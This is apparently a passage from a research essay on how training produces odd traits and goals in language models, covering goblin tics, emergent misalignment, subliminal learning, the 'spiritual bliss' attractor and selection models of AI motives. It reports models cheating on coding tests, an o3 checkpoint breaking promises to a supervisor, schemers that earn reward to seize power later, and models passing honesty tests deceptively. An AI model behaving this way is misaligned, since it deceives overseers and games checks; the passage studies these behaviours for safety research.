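### Useless words in a model's reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and parts of it can look pointless. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper from Apollo Research and OpenAI, reported that OpenAI's o3 used words such as "overshadow" and "illusions" in strange ways. Arun Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, also from 2025, examined 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote unreadable passages before giving readable answers.

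In a 2025 essay, *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Caleb Biddulph argued that many patterns in chains of thought are leftovers from training that the model does not use to reach its answer. Such a pattern may have helped earlier in training and then lost its use, in which case training did select for it. Or it may never have helped, but happened to occur in responses that earned a high reward.

Chance reinforcement is certainly possible when the reward depends only on the final answer. Mao and colleagues' runs contain an example, although they were not studying chains of thought. They asked for each answer on a line marked with "####". One checkpoint initially used this or another standard marker in 93.5% of its responses. After training with random rewards, four of its eight runs ended above 50% accuracy. In these four, the share of responses with a marker was 100%, 50.5%, 0% and 0%. The rewards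 did not depend on the marker, so whether the habit survived seems to have been due to chance alone.

In ordinary training, the odd words may be useful. Jose found that accuracy fell by 53% when a model had to continue from only the readable parts of its reasoning, which suggests that the unreadable parts helped. But deleting them also leaves the model with broken, unfamiliar text, which could reduce accuracy even if the unreadable parts did nothing. When Jose sampled many responses to the same question, the more readable ones were neither more nor less accurate. This could mean that the unreadable parts are useless, or that readable and unreadable reasoning work equally well.

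A faulty grader can also select for useless words. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which another language model judged the answers and tended to approve anything that began like a solution. Eventually, 94% of the trained model's outputs were just the phrase "Thought Process:". The phrase earned the reward, though a reader might mistake it for a meaningless habit. In another experiment, a grader wrongly accepted answers that contained a certain trigger word. The model learned to exploit this when the grader always accepted the word, but not when the grader accepted it only half the time.

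Repeating the training with new seeds would help separate these explanations, because chance should favour different odd words in different runs. The rule d < 1/√t also makes drift less plausible for a word that is common throughout a very large run, because even a tiny effect on accuracy would outweigh chance. Drift is more plausible for words that were rare at first or that come after the model has settled on its answer.

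### Amplified or built?

Random rewards greatly improved only models that could already do most of the task. Qwen wrote code in most of its answers before the training. Nathan Lambert, one of Shao's co-authors, concluded in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* that much of the training simply made the model use its code reasoning more. None of 200 random-reward runs on OLMo-2 pretraining checkpoints reached 50% on arithmetic. Large gains appeared only after the model had begun training on material that included similar problems.

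A low score before reinforcement learning does not prove that the ability was missing. Two of the pretraining checkpoints each solved 3.5% of the problems, but training with true rewards raised one to at most 8.5% and the other to as much as 55%. The second had evidently learned something that its answers did not yet show. Random rewards could bring out such an ability in a later checkpoint without creating it. Mao and colleagues add that the improvement may be no more than a more reliable way of producing answers. All 15 of their runs that ended at 50% or more scored below 50% when the answer also had to be in the requested format.

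Writing code to solve a maths problem is a complex behaviour, but pretraining had selected for it by rewarding accurate prediction of texts that contained such solutions. Random rewards changed how often the model used it. These experiments don't show that random rewards assembled a new ability from parts, or that chance gains accumulated. If gains had accumulated, more of the 96 later OLMo-2 runs would have kept them. Accuracy reached 50% at some point in 35 of those runs, but only 15 were still at that level when training ended.

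## When a model acquires an odd trait, was the trait selected after all?

In the experiments with random rewards, researchers knew the cause and looked for its effects. Developers usually start with a finished model that has an odd habit and need to explain it. Researchers have tried to find the causes of at least four such traits: a chatbot's fondness for goblins, broad misbehaviour after narrow training, a preference that passes from one model to another through lists of numbers, and a tendency towards mysticism when a model talks to itself.

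### Goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins a few times asked the investigators to include the word. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4.

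Most of ChatGPT's mentions of goblins came from its optional "Nerdy" personality, which added instructions to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Per response, Nerdy mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions alone might have produced some of this, since they asked for playful language. But OpenAI had also trained its models to follow them by rewarding answers that suited the Nerdy personality. Its researchers compared the rewards for answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, answers with those words tended to score higher.

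The audit is good evidence that training selected for creature metaphors when the Nerdy instructions were present. It is weaker evidence that the metaphors caused the extra reward, because OpenAI does not seem to have scored the same answers with plainer words in place of the creature metaphors.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy instructions. But as mentions of goblins became more common in those answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the instructions.

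Equal proportions suggest that training changed something the model uses in both settings. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and adding a fixed amount to a word's score multiplies its odds by a fixed factor. Adding 0.7, for example, roughly doubles the odds, however common or rare the word was.

A toy model with two weights shows why a reward in one setting can have this effect. Let u be a weight that is active in every setting, and v one that is active only under the Nerdy instructions. The score of "goblin" is au + bv under the instructions and au without them, where a and b measure each weight's influence. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its influence, so u rises by ka and v by kb for some k. The score then rises by k(a² + b²) under the instructions and by ka² elsewhere. The share of the change that spreads is

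a²/(a² + b²)

This is 50% if the two weights have equal influence, and 80% if the shared weight has twice as much. The spread neither raises nor lowers the reward, so it is a by-product.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues tested what controls the spread of a habit in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026). They fine-tuned two small language models on four habits, one of which was putting the word "Goblin" in every answer. Each run used one of 15 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's question. They then tested each of the 120 resulting models under other prompts. Habits tended to spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default. The correlation between distance from the default and how little the habit spread was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

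After being trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", a Llama model mentioned them in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and 50.5% under others. Training under a playful-mentor prompt instead produced a gap of 62 percentage points, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. This seems to conflict with what happened at OpenAI, where the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which was also a playful mentor. Earlier training may explain the difference. When researchers first trained a model to mention goblins without any system prompt, flattery that it later learned under other prompts also spread more widely. OpenAI's models go through many stages of training, though they are also much larger and learned the habit through reinforcement learning.

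The team also added a penalty for changing the model's answers under its default prompt. In a Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant, this cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. The model could therefore learn the habit just as well without it spreading to other prompts, which is strong evidence that the spread was a by-product, at least in these small models.

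### Is the feedback loop a ratchet?

Developers often fine-tune models on text that earlier models wrote. OpenAI describes a loop in which rewarded answers contain a tic, the model produces the tic more often, some of its answers become fine-tuning data, and the next round of training makes the tic more common still. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, but it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

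During fine-tuning, making "goblin" likelier lowers the loss on any example that contains the word, so training selects for goblins even outside the Nerdy setting, although nobody wants them. The trait first spread as a by-product and was then selected for at the next stage, much as purifying selection comes to preserve a dependency that arose neutrally.

However, copying alone does not tend to make a habit more common. Suppose a model uses a word in a fraction x of its answers, and developers fine-tune it on N of those answers chosen at random. On average, the sample also contains the word at rate x, so training has no tendency to raise or lower the rate. The rate in the sample varies only by chance, as in genetic drift, with the N answers corresponding to N gene copies.

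For steady growth, the fine-tuning data has to contain more goblins than the model's ordinary answers do. This could happen if a reward helped to choose the examples, or if answers from the Nerdy setting entered the data without their instructions. If a share m of the data came from a setting where the word appears at rate y, a model that matched the data exactly would end at

x_new = (1 − m)x + my

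If Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the training data and mentioned goblins 78 times as often as the other answers, one round of training would nearly triple the ordinary rate. If the Nerdy rate stayed fixed, further rounds would only bring the ordinary rate closer to it. The ordinary rate could grow beyond that only if a reward kept raising the Nerdy rate.

Training on a model's own answers can also weaken a habit. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes tests in which researchers fine-tuned models with implanted bad behaviour on the models' own most likely answers. This tended to reduce the behaviour, with about 70% of results for cheating on rewards and 80% for emergent misalignment going in that direction. One likely reason is that always choosing the most likely words removes habits that appear in only a minority of answers.

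The goblin loop can preserve and amplify a habit, but it is not a ratchet in the sense that constructive neutral evolution requires, because no other part of the model seems to have come to depend on goblins. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training too early to benefit, so as a stopgap OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" (quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*).

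### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 by fine-tuning language models on replies that contained insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how the models then wrote insecure code and also gave toxic and otherwise troubling answers to ordinary questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model.

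Two controls narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code did not misbehave in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Flawed code alone was therefore not enough. The misbehavior seems to have depended on what the code implied about the assistant, since it is malicious to slip security holes into a user's program but not to write them for a lesson.

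The size of the effect depends on the model, the training data and the questions. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which average harmlessness ranged from 73 to 99 across questions (higher is safer). In most of their experiments, misbehaviour increased as the loss on the narrow training data fell.

The fine-tuning loss did not include replies to ordinary questions, so being unpleasant in those replies could not have lowered it. There is firm evidence that the broad misbehaviour is a by-product of learning the narrow task. It is less clear why the by-product appears, since a model could in principle write insecure code and otherwise behave as before.

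The best available explanation is that the broad change is easier to learn. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who compared general and narrow solutions on measures of efficiency and stability and found the general one much easier to reach. The two-weight model illustrates how this could happen. If pretraining has given the model a shared tendency that strongly affects many kinds of answer, gradient descent will change that tendency more than a weight that matters only for code. Training selects for the shared tendency because it lowers the loss, and the tendency's effects outside coding are by-products.

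Zhao and colleagues' results support this account. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on examples of cheating, then gave it coding tasks where it could pass the visible tests with a program that failed hidden ones. After ordinary fine-tuning, it cheated on 69.0% of tasks under its training prompt and 69.5% under other prompts. With the penalty for changing its default answers, it cheated on 74.2% under the training prompt and 10.7% under others. A narrow solution, in which the model cheated mostly under the training prompt, therefore fitted the training at least as well, but ordinary fine-tuning did not find it. Neither the examples nor the loss favoured the broad solution. Fine-tuning reached it because of how the pretrained network was organised and because gradient descent tends to change whatever has most influence.

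Some of the misbehaviour may arise because fine-tuning partly overwrites the model's earlier safety training. To avoid data written by other models, Zhang and colleagues collected answers to chemistry questions from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer network. Fine-tuning on the most down-voted answers made models broadly misaligned, and fine-tuning on the most up-voted ones did so to a lesser extent. Good chemistry answers hardly suggest a malicious author, so overwritten safety training is a likelier explanation. Nothing in the new loss maintained that training, so it could erode, just as a gene can decay once selection no longer preserves it.

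### Good behaviour spreads too

If bad behaviour generalises because it changes a shared tendency, good behaviour should generalise in the same way. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They described 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model generate realistic conversations to test those traits. These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning. They gave a comparison model only ordinary training, using the same amount of computing power.

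The team then ran 53 evaluations that other researchers or OpenAI teams had built independently. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements were statistically significant, as were 3 declines.

A stricter version used only conversations about health for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. In one of these, a coding task with tests that were impossible to pass honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

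The next experiment shows that the improvement depended on what was rewarded. The team trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved significantly on seven. The reward for beneficial traits selected for good conduct in the training conversations, and the improvement elsewhere was a by-product.

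Whether the trait was selected depends on how broadly one defines it. If the trait is honesty, then a reward that strengthened honesty in conversations about health selected for it, and honesty about code is the same trait in a new setting. But if the trait is "does not cheat on coding tests", the special reward never applied to it. Jagadeesh and colleagues favour the broader description and suggest that fairly few tendencies may underlie many kinds of good conduct. Their data give this suggestion modest support. Across OpenAI's models, a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation in scores on different alignment evaluations, but the average correlation between those scores was only about 0.11.

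The model also became more cautious, and its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The extra refusals do not explain the main result, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the team counted only questions that neither model had refused.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Goblins in training data are easy to find, but some traits can pass between models without leaving any recognisable sign in the text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), who repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the steps:

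1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of these replies.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often chooses cats more than it did before. The method works for some other animals too. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the share of a student's answers mentioning wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

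Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that makes this less mysterious. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and that the teacher acquires a trait through one small step of gradient descent on some loss L_T. Its weights move by

δ = −α∇L_T(θ₀)

Now take any unrelated input, and let J be the matrix of slopes that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the network's output on that input. The teacher's output has changed by about Jδ. The student takes one step to bring its own output closer to the teacher's, which moves its weights by

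Δθ = ηJᵀJδ

where η is the student's learning rate. The effect on the teacher's original loss is approximately

∇L_T · Δθ = −(η/α)‖Jδ‖²

This can never be positive. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore moves the student towards the teacher's trait, or leaves the student unchanged if the change does not affect the output on that input (Jδ = 0).

The shared starting point matters because the result uses the same J for both models. The teacher's J turns a change in its weights into a change in its output, and the student's step turns that change in output back into a change in weights. If the student starts with different weights, the same outputs correspond to different changes inside it, and those changes may have nothing to do with cats. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) adds that shuffling the numbers in the teacher's replies destroys the effect, so the preference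 is not encoded in anything like the meaning of the numbers.

The theorem covers only one small training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem guarantees nothing about long training once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) reports that the helpful alignment persisted beyond the first step in a small network that recognises digits. The cat experiment also differs from the theorem's setting because the teacher receives an instruction and its weights don't change.

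*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to a model's internal activity. Fine-tuning a student model on the replies of a teacher model given such an instruction produced a similar vector in the student. When the team removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers used for training, hardly any of the preference passed to the student. Undoing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of its preference.

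Training selected for the vector because learning it helped the student predict the teacher's numbers. No training example mentioned animals, so liking cats could not lower the loss and was a by-product. The mathematics and the experiments both support this conclusion, but the effect is fragile. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, it depended on LoRA, a method that restricts fine-tuning to a simple kind of change in each weight matrix, and it vanished when they fine-tuned all the weights freely. It also depended on the prompt. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with its usual system prompt did so in only 12.9% without it.

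Whether a by-product appears can also depend on the optimiser, even when the task and data stay the same. Blank and colleagues found that plain SGD did not transmit the preference, because a few weights with very large gradients dominated its steps. Adam rescales each weight's step, which lets a weak but consistent signal build up. In Frank's equation, the two optimisers apply different metrics M to the force from the loss.

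Developers who train on model-written text may therefore need to do more than filter out suspicious words. A filter that catches mentions of goblins would still miss a preference carried by ordinary numbers. That risk is mainly limited to models with a common origin.

### Spiritual bliss

The hardest of these traits to explain appears when a model talks to a copy of itself. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a May 2025 report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies that were told little more than that they could do as they liked. In 90–100% of them, the copies soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by 30 turns most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, blank space or emoji, including 2,725 spiral emoji in one conversation. The word "consciousness"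 appeared in all 200 conversations that Anthropic analysed, an average of about 96 times in each.

Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations tend to move toward from many starting points. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though these gave Claude a particular task or role. But when the copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the mysticism began.

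Anthropic wrote that Claude's mystical replies emerged "without intentional training". Training could still have selected for them, because a reward can favour something nobody intended, as happened with the goblins. An audit could check whether Claude's rewards favoured these replies, but Anthropic does not seem to have published one.

Most proposed explanations treat bliss as a by-product of a friendly character. Scott Alexander suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie" (*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, Astral Codex Ten). He suggests that when two copies talk, they amplify this slight leaning in each other. Sam Bowman of Anthropic told Asterisk that he thought this was about right (Bowman and Fish, *Claude Finds God*).

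A barely visible tendency could have this effect because it can compound across replies. If each reply is 10% more effusive than the last, effusiveness grows 117-fold over 50 replies, while if each is 10% less effusive, it falls to half a percent of its starting level. Training that rewards individual replies could therefore select for slight warmth without rewarding the state that warmth leads to. Small differences in training could also determine whether a model reaches that state.

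This explanation does not account for all of the behaviour. An interviewer pointed out that a feedback loop should make conversations more and more manic, but these eventually calm down into near silence. Fish noted that they pass through distinct phases rather than going further in one direction. He was also surprised that this one theme so dominated the others. Bowman said that comparing versions of Claude does not help much because they differ in their pretraining data and in many parts of their fine-tuning.

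Other companies' models provide a partial test. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) had copies of seven models exchange 60 messages. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss state within the first half of the conversation, while Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 nano and Grok 4.3 mostly did not. The researchers suggest that the state reflects the dynamics of dialogue rather than any particular model.

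The results count against a cause unique to Anthropic's training. But dialogue alone cannot fully explain the bliss state, since three models had the same kind of dialogue and mostly did not enter that state. The results also don't rule out a trained friendly character as a cause, because all seven models are assistants. The pretraining data for newer models may also have included descriptions of Claude's bliss. Bowman thinks written descriptions of how language models behave can help cause that behaviour.

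The behaviour has also changed in later versions of Claude. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of tests in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists each model's most common main topic. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4, in about 72% of conversations, and performativity for Claude Opus 4.6, in about 46%. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, and 55% ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself. Something in training evidently affects the behaviour, but these models differ in too many ways to tell what.

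The trait most plausibly arose as a by-product of selection for warmth and curiosity, but the evidence is much weaker than for the other traits. Nobody seems to have trained otherwise identical models with and without the friendly character, or repeated Claude's training with new random seeds to see whether chance plays a part.

### Traits that were already there

A malicious character or a spiritual dialogue is far more complex than the training change that brought it out. The complexity appears to come from pretraining, and later training mainly changes how readily the model uses what it already learned.

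The clearest evidence comes from Blank and colleagues, who added random vectors to teachers' internal activity and trained students on the resulting numbers. The students learned these vectors too, but acquired no recognisable preference. A vector produced a trait only if it already had a meaning in the original model. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, the original model did not favour the animal when the teacher's vector was added directly to it, and neither did a student trained on the teacher's numbers. Training on the numbers could activate only a preference that the model was already able to express.

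There is weaker evidence of the same kind for emergent misalignment. Zhang and colleagues used the original model's internal activity on different questions to predict how safely a fine-tuned model would answer them. Their predictions accounted for between 20% and 50% of the variation in safety across questions. The rest depended on other factors, including the fine-tuning data.

Anthropic's *persona selection model* is a general account of this pattern. It holds that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If so, training the Assistant to write malicious code would also make it more like the kind of character who would write it.

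Anthropic is not sure how complete this account is. Training after pretraining might also give models goals of their own, separate from any character they play. Developers greatly increased the amount of this training during 2025, and Anthropic suggests that models trained this way for longer and more intensively may behave less like characters from human writing. Their traits could then have quite different origins.

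## Are a model's goals best explained by what training rewarded?

Anthropic has suggested that later training might give models goals of their own. This raises a harder question than the goblins did, because a goal can guide a model's choices in situations unlike anything in training. A goal, or motive, here means a pattern inside the network that favours actions the model predicts will bring about some outcome. The word doesn't imply feelings, and one model can have several goals that apply in different circumstances.

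The adaptationist answer starts from the fact that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever led to highly rewarded behaviour. A goal that makes a model behave in rewarded ways should therefore gain influence, and one that reduces reward should lose it.

### Predicting goals from selection

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, turned this idea into a method. They imagine a coding model whose reward is the number of tests it passes, including faulty ones, plus a score that a second network, the reward model, gives its code. To assess a possible goal, they diagram what causes reward and ask how much reward a model would earn by pursuing that goal competently. A model whose only goal was to pass the correct tests would earn a lot of reward. It would earn more if its goals also included passing the faulty tests and scoring highly with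 the reward model.

Models with very different goals can earn the maximum reward in training. A reward-seeker's goal is reward itself, so it does whatever it expects the grader to reward. A schemer's goal is something beyond training, such as a world full of paperclips, and it earns reward to keep its influence after training ends. A kludge has a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing tests and scoring well with the reward model, that together produce the same behaviour. After training, the schemer would try to gain power, and the reward-seeker would probably go on doing what a grader would reward. The kludge's behaviour would depend on its drives.

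If the reward is flawed, a model that pursues the goal its developers intended will not get the maximum reward. For example, a model that sincerely follows instructions gets less reward than it could wherever disobeying them scores higher.

Selection cannot distinguish between goals that earn the same reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris add "implicit priors", their term for everything besides reward that makes a goal more or less likely. Simplicity may favour reward-seekers and schemers, since one general goal covers every task. Scheming is also more likely because a great many long-term goals would lead to it. Speed favours kludges, because acting on a habit takes less reasoning than making a plan. Pretraining also affects which goals are likely. Many models probably finish reinforcement learning without some forms of cheating that would have earned reward, because they never tried them.

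Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) widens the list to include a model that wants to be deployed, regardless of the reward it gets. Developers might distinguish this model from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. The reward-seeker accepts, while the deployment-seeker refuses because accepting might lead the developers not to release it. If developers discard models that fail such tests, they add a second round of selection, which favours good models but also schemers clever enough to pass.

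The method's supporters recognise that it has limits. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), says the most important thing it omits is how a model's own reflection affects its goals.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A goal can be well suited to training and still be too rare at the start to spread. The essay *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to examine when reward-seeking would become dominant despite starting out rare. In the toy model, an AI handles each kind of task either by reasoning about what earns reward or by relying on habits specific to that task. Both approaches improve with practice, and the one used more often improves faster. Success on one task also makes the same approach somewhat more common on others.

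When training uses a single kind of task, reward-seeking dominates if it starts with an advantage and the habits are slow to catch up, or if it improves very quickly. Otherwise the habits dominate. Adding more kinds of task helps reward-seeking because its gains add up across them.

A simplified calculation shows the effect. Suppose that on each kind of task, reward-seeking gains 2 units of log-odds before the habits catch up, and that a tenth of this gain carries over to every other kind. With N kinds of task, its total gain on each is

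2[1 + 0.1(N − 1)]

Raising reward-seeking from one response in a million to one in two takes 13.8 units, which requires about 60 kinds of task. With only one kind, reward-seeking would stop rising at about seven responses in a million.

The essay's conclusion depends on its assumptions. In the essay's simulations, training favours reward-seeking when it improves performance on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as narrow habits do. The simulations also assume that every response is either reward-seeking or not, and that getting better at a task by habit does not help the model when it reasons about reward. A motive that starts out in only one in a million responses might never be sampled, in which case training could not strengthen it.

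Van der Weij and colleagues have since proposed a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). It separately measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, which would let researchers test arguments like this one quantitatively. The team checked it in experiments with different training setups and models.

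### Evidence from o3

Reward-seeking is easy to confuse with reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a program that learned to spin a boat in circles for points. The program hacked its reward but was not seeking it, because it had no concept of reward. A model might also seek reward without hacking it, for example by refusing to cheat only because it expects the grader to notice. Its behaviour would look exactly as its developers intended.

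In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that care about users. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. A model that cares about users should write in the users' preferred style in both cases, while a reward-seeker should write in the grader's. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's, models tended to infer that the other party wanted the same thing.

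The team applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, but results were mixed on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less over the run.

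In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and finishing the task. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing and leaders who wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewarded finishing | Broke promise when grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
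| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents. The main change was therefore that it became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A similar gap appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify reports.

Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better, along with other explanations, and judged that none accounted for the results. Still, all four checkpoints came from one run, so another seed might not have produced the same trend. Models that researchers trained to cheat on tests provide further evidence that training can increase reward-seeking. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

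The trend does not seem universal. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 study with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not overturn the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning with a checkable reward always makes a model seek reward.

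### Selection without a fixed goal

Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that people often misunderstand what reward does. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to change the weights, and the trained model need not have reward as a goal. In Turner's phrase, reward "chisels" patterns of thought into a network. For example, suppose a robot earns reward for picking up rubbish. Training may strengthen a circuit that makes the robot reach for rubbish whenever its camera detects some. This circuit works without representing reward, and the robot may have no drive to tamper with its reward counter.

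Turner's argument shows that a highly rewarded model need not be a reward-seeker, which Højmark and colleagues accept. It cannot rule out that some models become reward-seekers, since reward can also strengthen reasoning about the grader. The argument also relies on selection throughout, since reward builds the rubbish-grabbing circuit because grabbing rubbish earned reward.

What a model already does at the start of training matters on this view, because reward can strengthen only what the model tries. The essay *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* (2026) makes the same point about motives. The research group Geodesic worked out a toy case in which a model has several possible motives and each has a score, θᵢ. The probability pᵢ of acting on a motive is proportional to e^θᵢ. Training on the average reward changes the scores at the rate

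dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

where rᵢ is the reward that motive i earns and r̄ is the current average. Now take two motives, a and b, that both earn the highest reward, r. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

d/dt ln(pₐ/p_b) = (pₐ − p_b)(r − r̄)

The right-hand side is positive if a is more common and the model still sometimes fails. The motive that is more common early on therefore becomes even more common relative to the other, although both receive the same reward.

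Suppose the model succeeds by acting on motive a in 12% of attempts and on motive b in 8%, and fails in the rest. By the time it succeeds in 99% of attempts, a accounts for about 89% of the successes, up from 60%. The reward pushed the model to succeed, but the algorithm determined how the gains were divided between the motives. A rule that changed each score by rᵢ − r̄, without the factor pᵢ, would have kept the split at 60 to 40. The widening gap between the motives is therefore a kind of optimiser bias. Geodesic acknowledge that it may not hold for models whose probabilities depend on their weights in another way.

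If the two motives start out equally strong, random drift from sampling determines which one wins, and the algorithm then locks it in. In Geodesic's simulations, some runs that started this way moved towards one motive and some towards the other, and they spread further apart with small batches and large steps.

The results change if one motive earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest attempts at a task earn an average reward of 0.8 and cheating earns 1. A model that starts out rarely cheating first learns to do the task honestly, but it learns to cheat if training continues long enough. Starting out mostly honest can delay the effects of a flawed reward but not remove them, at least in this example.

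Geodesic also set up two motives that produced the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives had identical training records, but only those that began with more of the aligned motive behaved well in new situations. Geodesic cite an experiment in which Barzdukas and colleagues found similar dynamics in language models, though they had deliberately fine-tuned the competing motives into the models.

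Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They compare AI training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, partly by favouring a taste for sweetness. Once people could make calorie-free sweeteners, many chose them, which satisfy the taste without providing the energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to produce equally indirect proxies, and think nobody could predict from the reward what a powerful AI would eventually want.

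All of these positions are compatible with selection. Turner denies only that selection must produce a desire for reward. In Geodesic's models, the starting point and chance determine which of the equally rewarded motives develops. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection shaped the taste for sweetness, but deny that anyone could have foreseen it. Even when chance determines the motive, training has selected for it in Sober's sense if it caused the behaviour that earned reward. A goal that training did not select for would have to be one that did not help to earn reward.

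### Could a goal arise by drift?

An equation from biology shows why such a goal must first appear in behaviour before training can strengthen it directly. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied it to language models. Let s be 1 if a response shows a trait and 0 if it does not, and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency is

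ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation, for traits that belong to the response itself. If a fraction p of responses shows the trait, the covariance equals

p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

where ω₁ and ω₀ are the averages of ω for responses with and without the trait. When these averages differ by 0.1, a trait found in half of all responses gains 2.5 percentage points. One found in a thousandth of them gains only 0.01 points, and one that never appears gains nothing.

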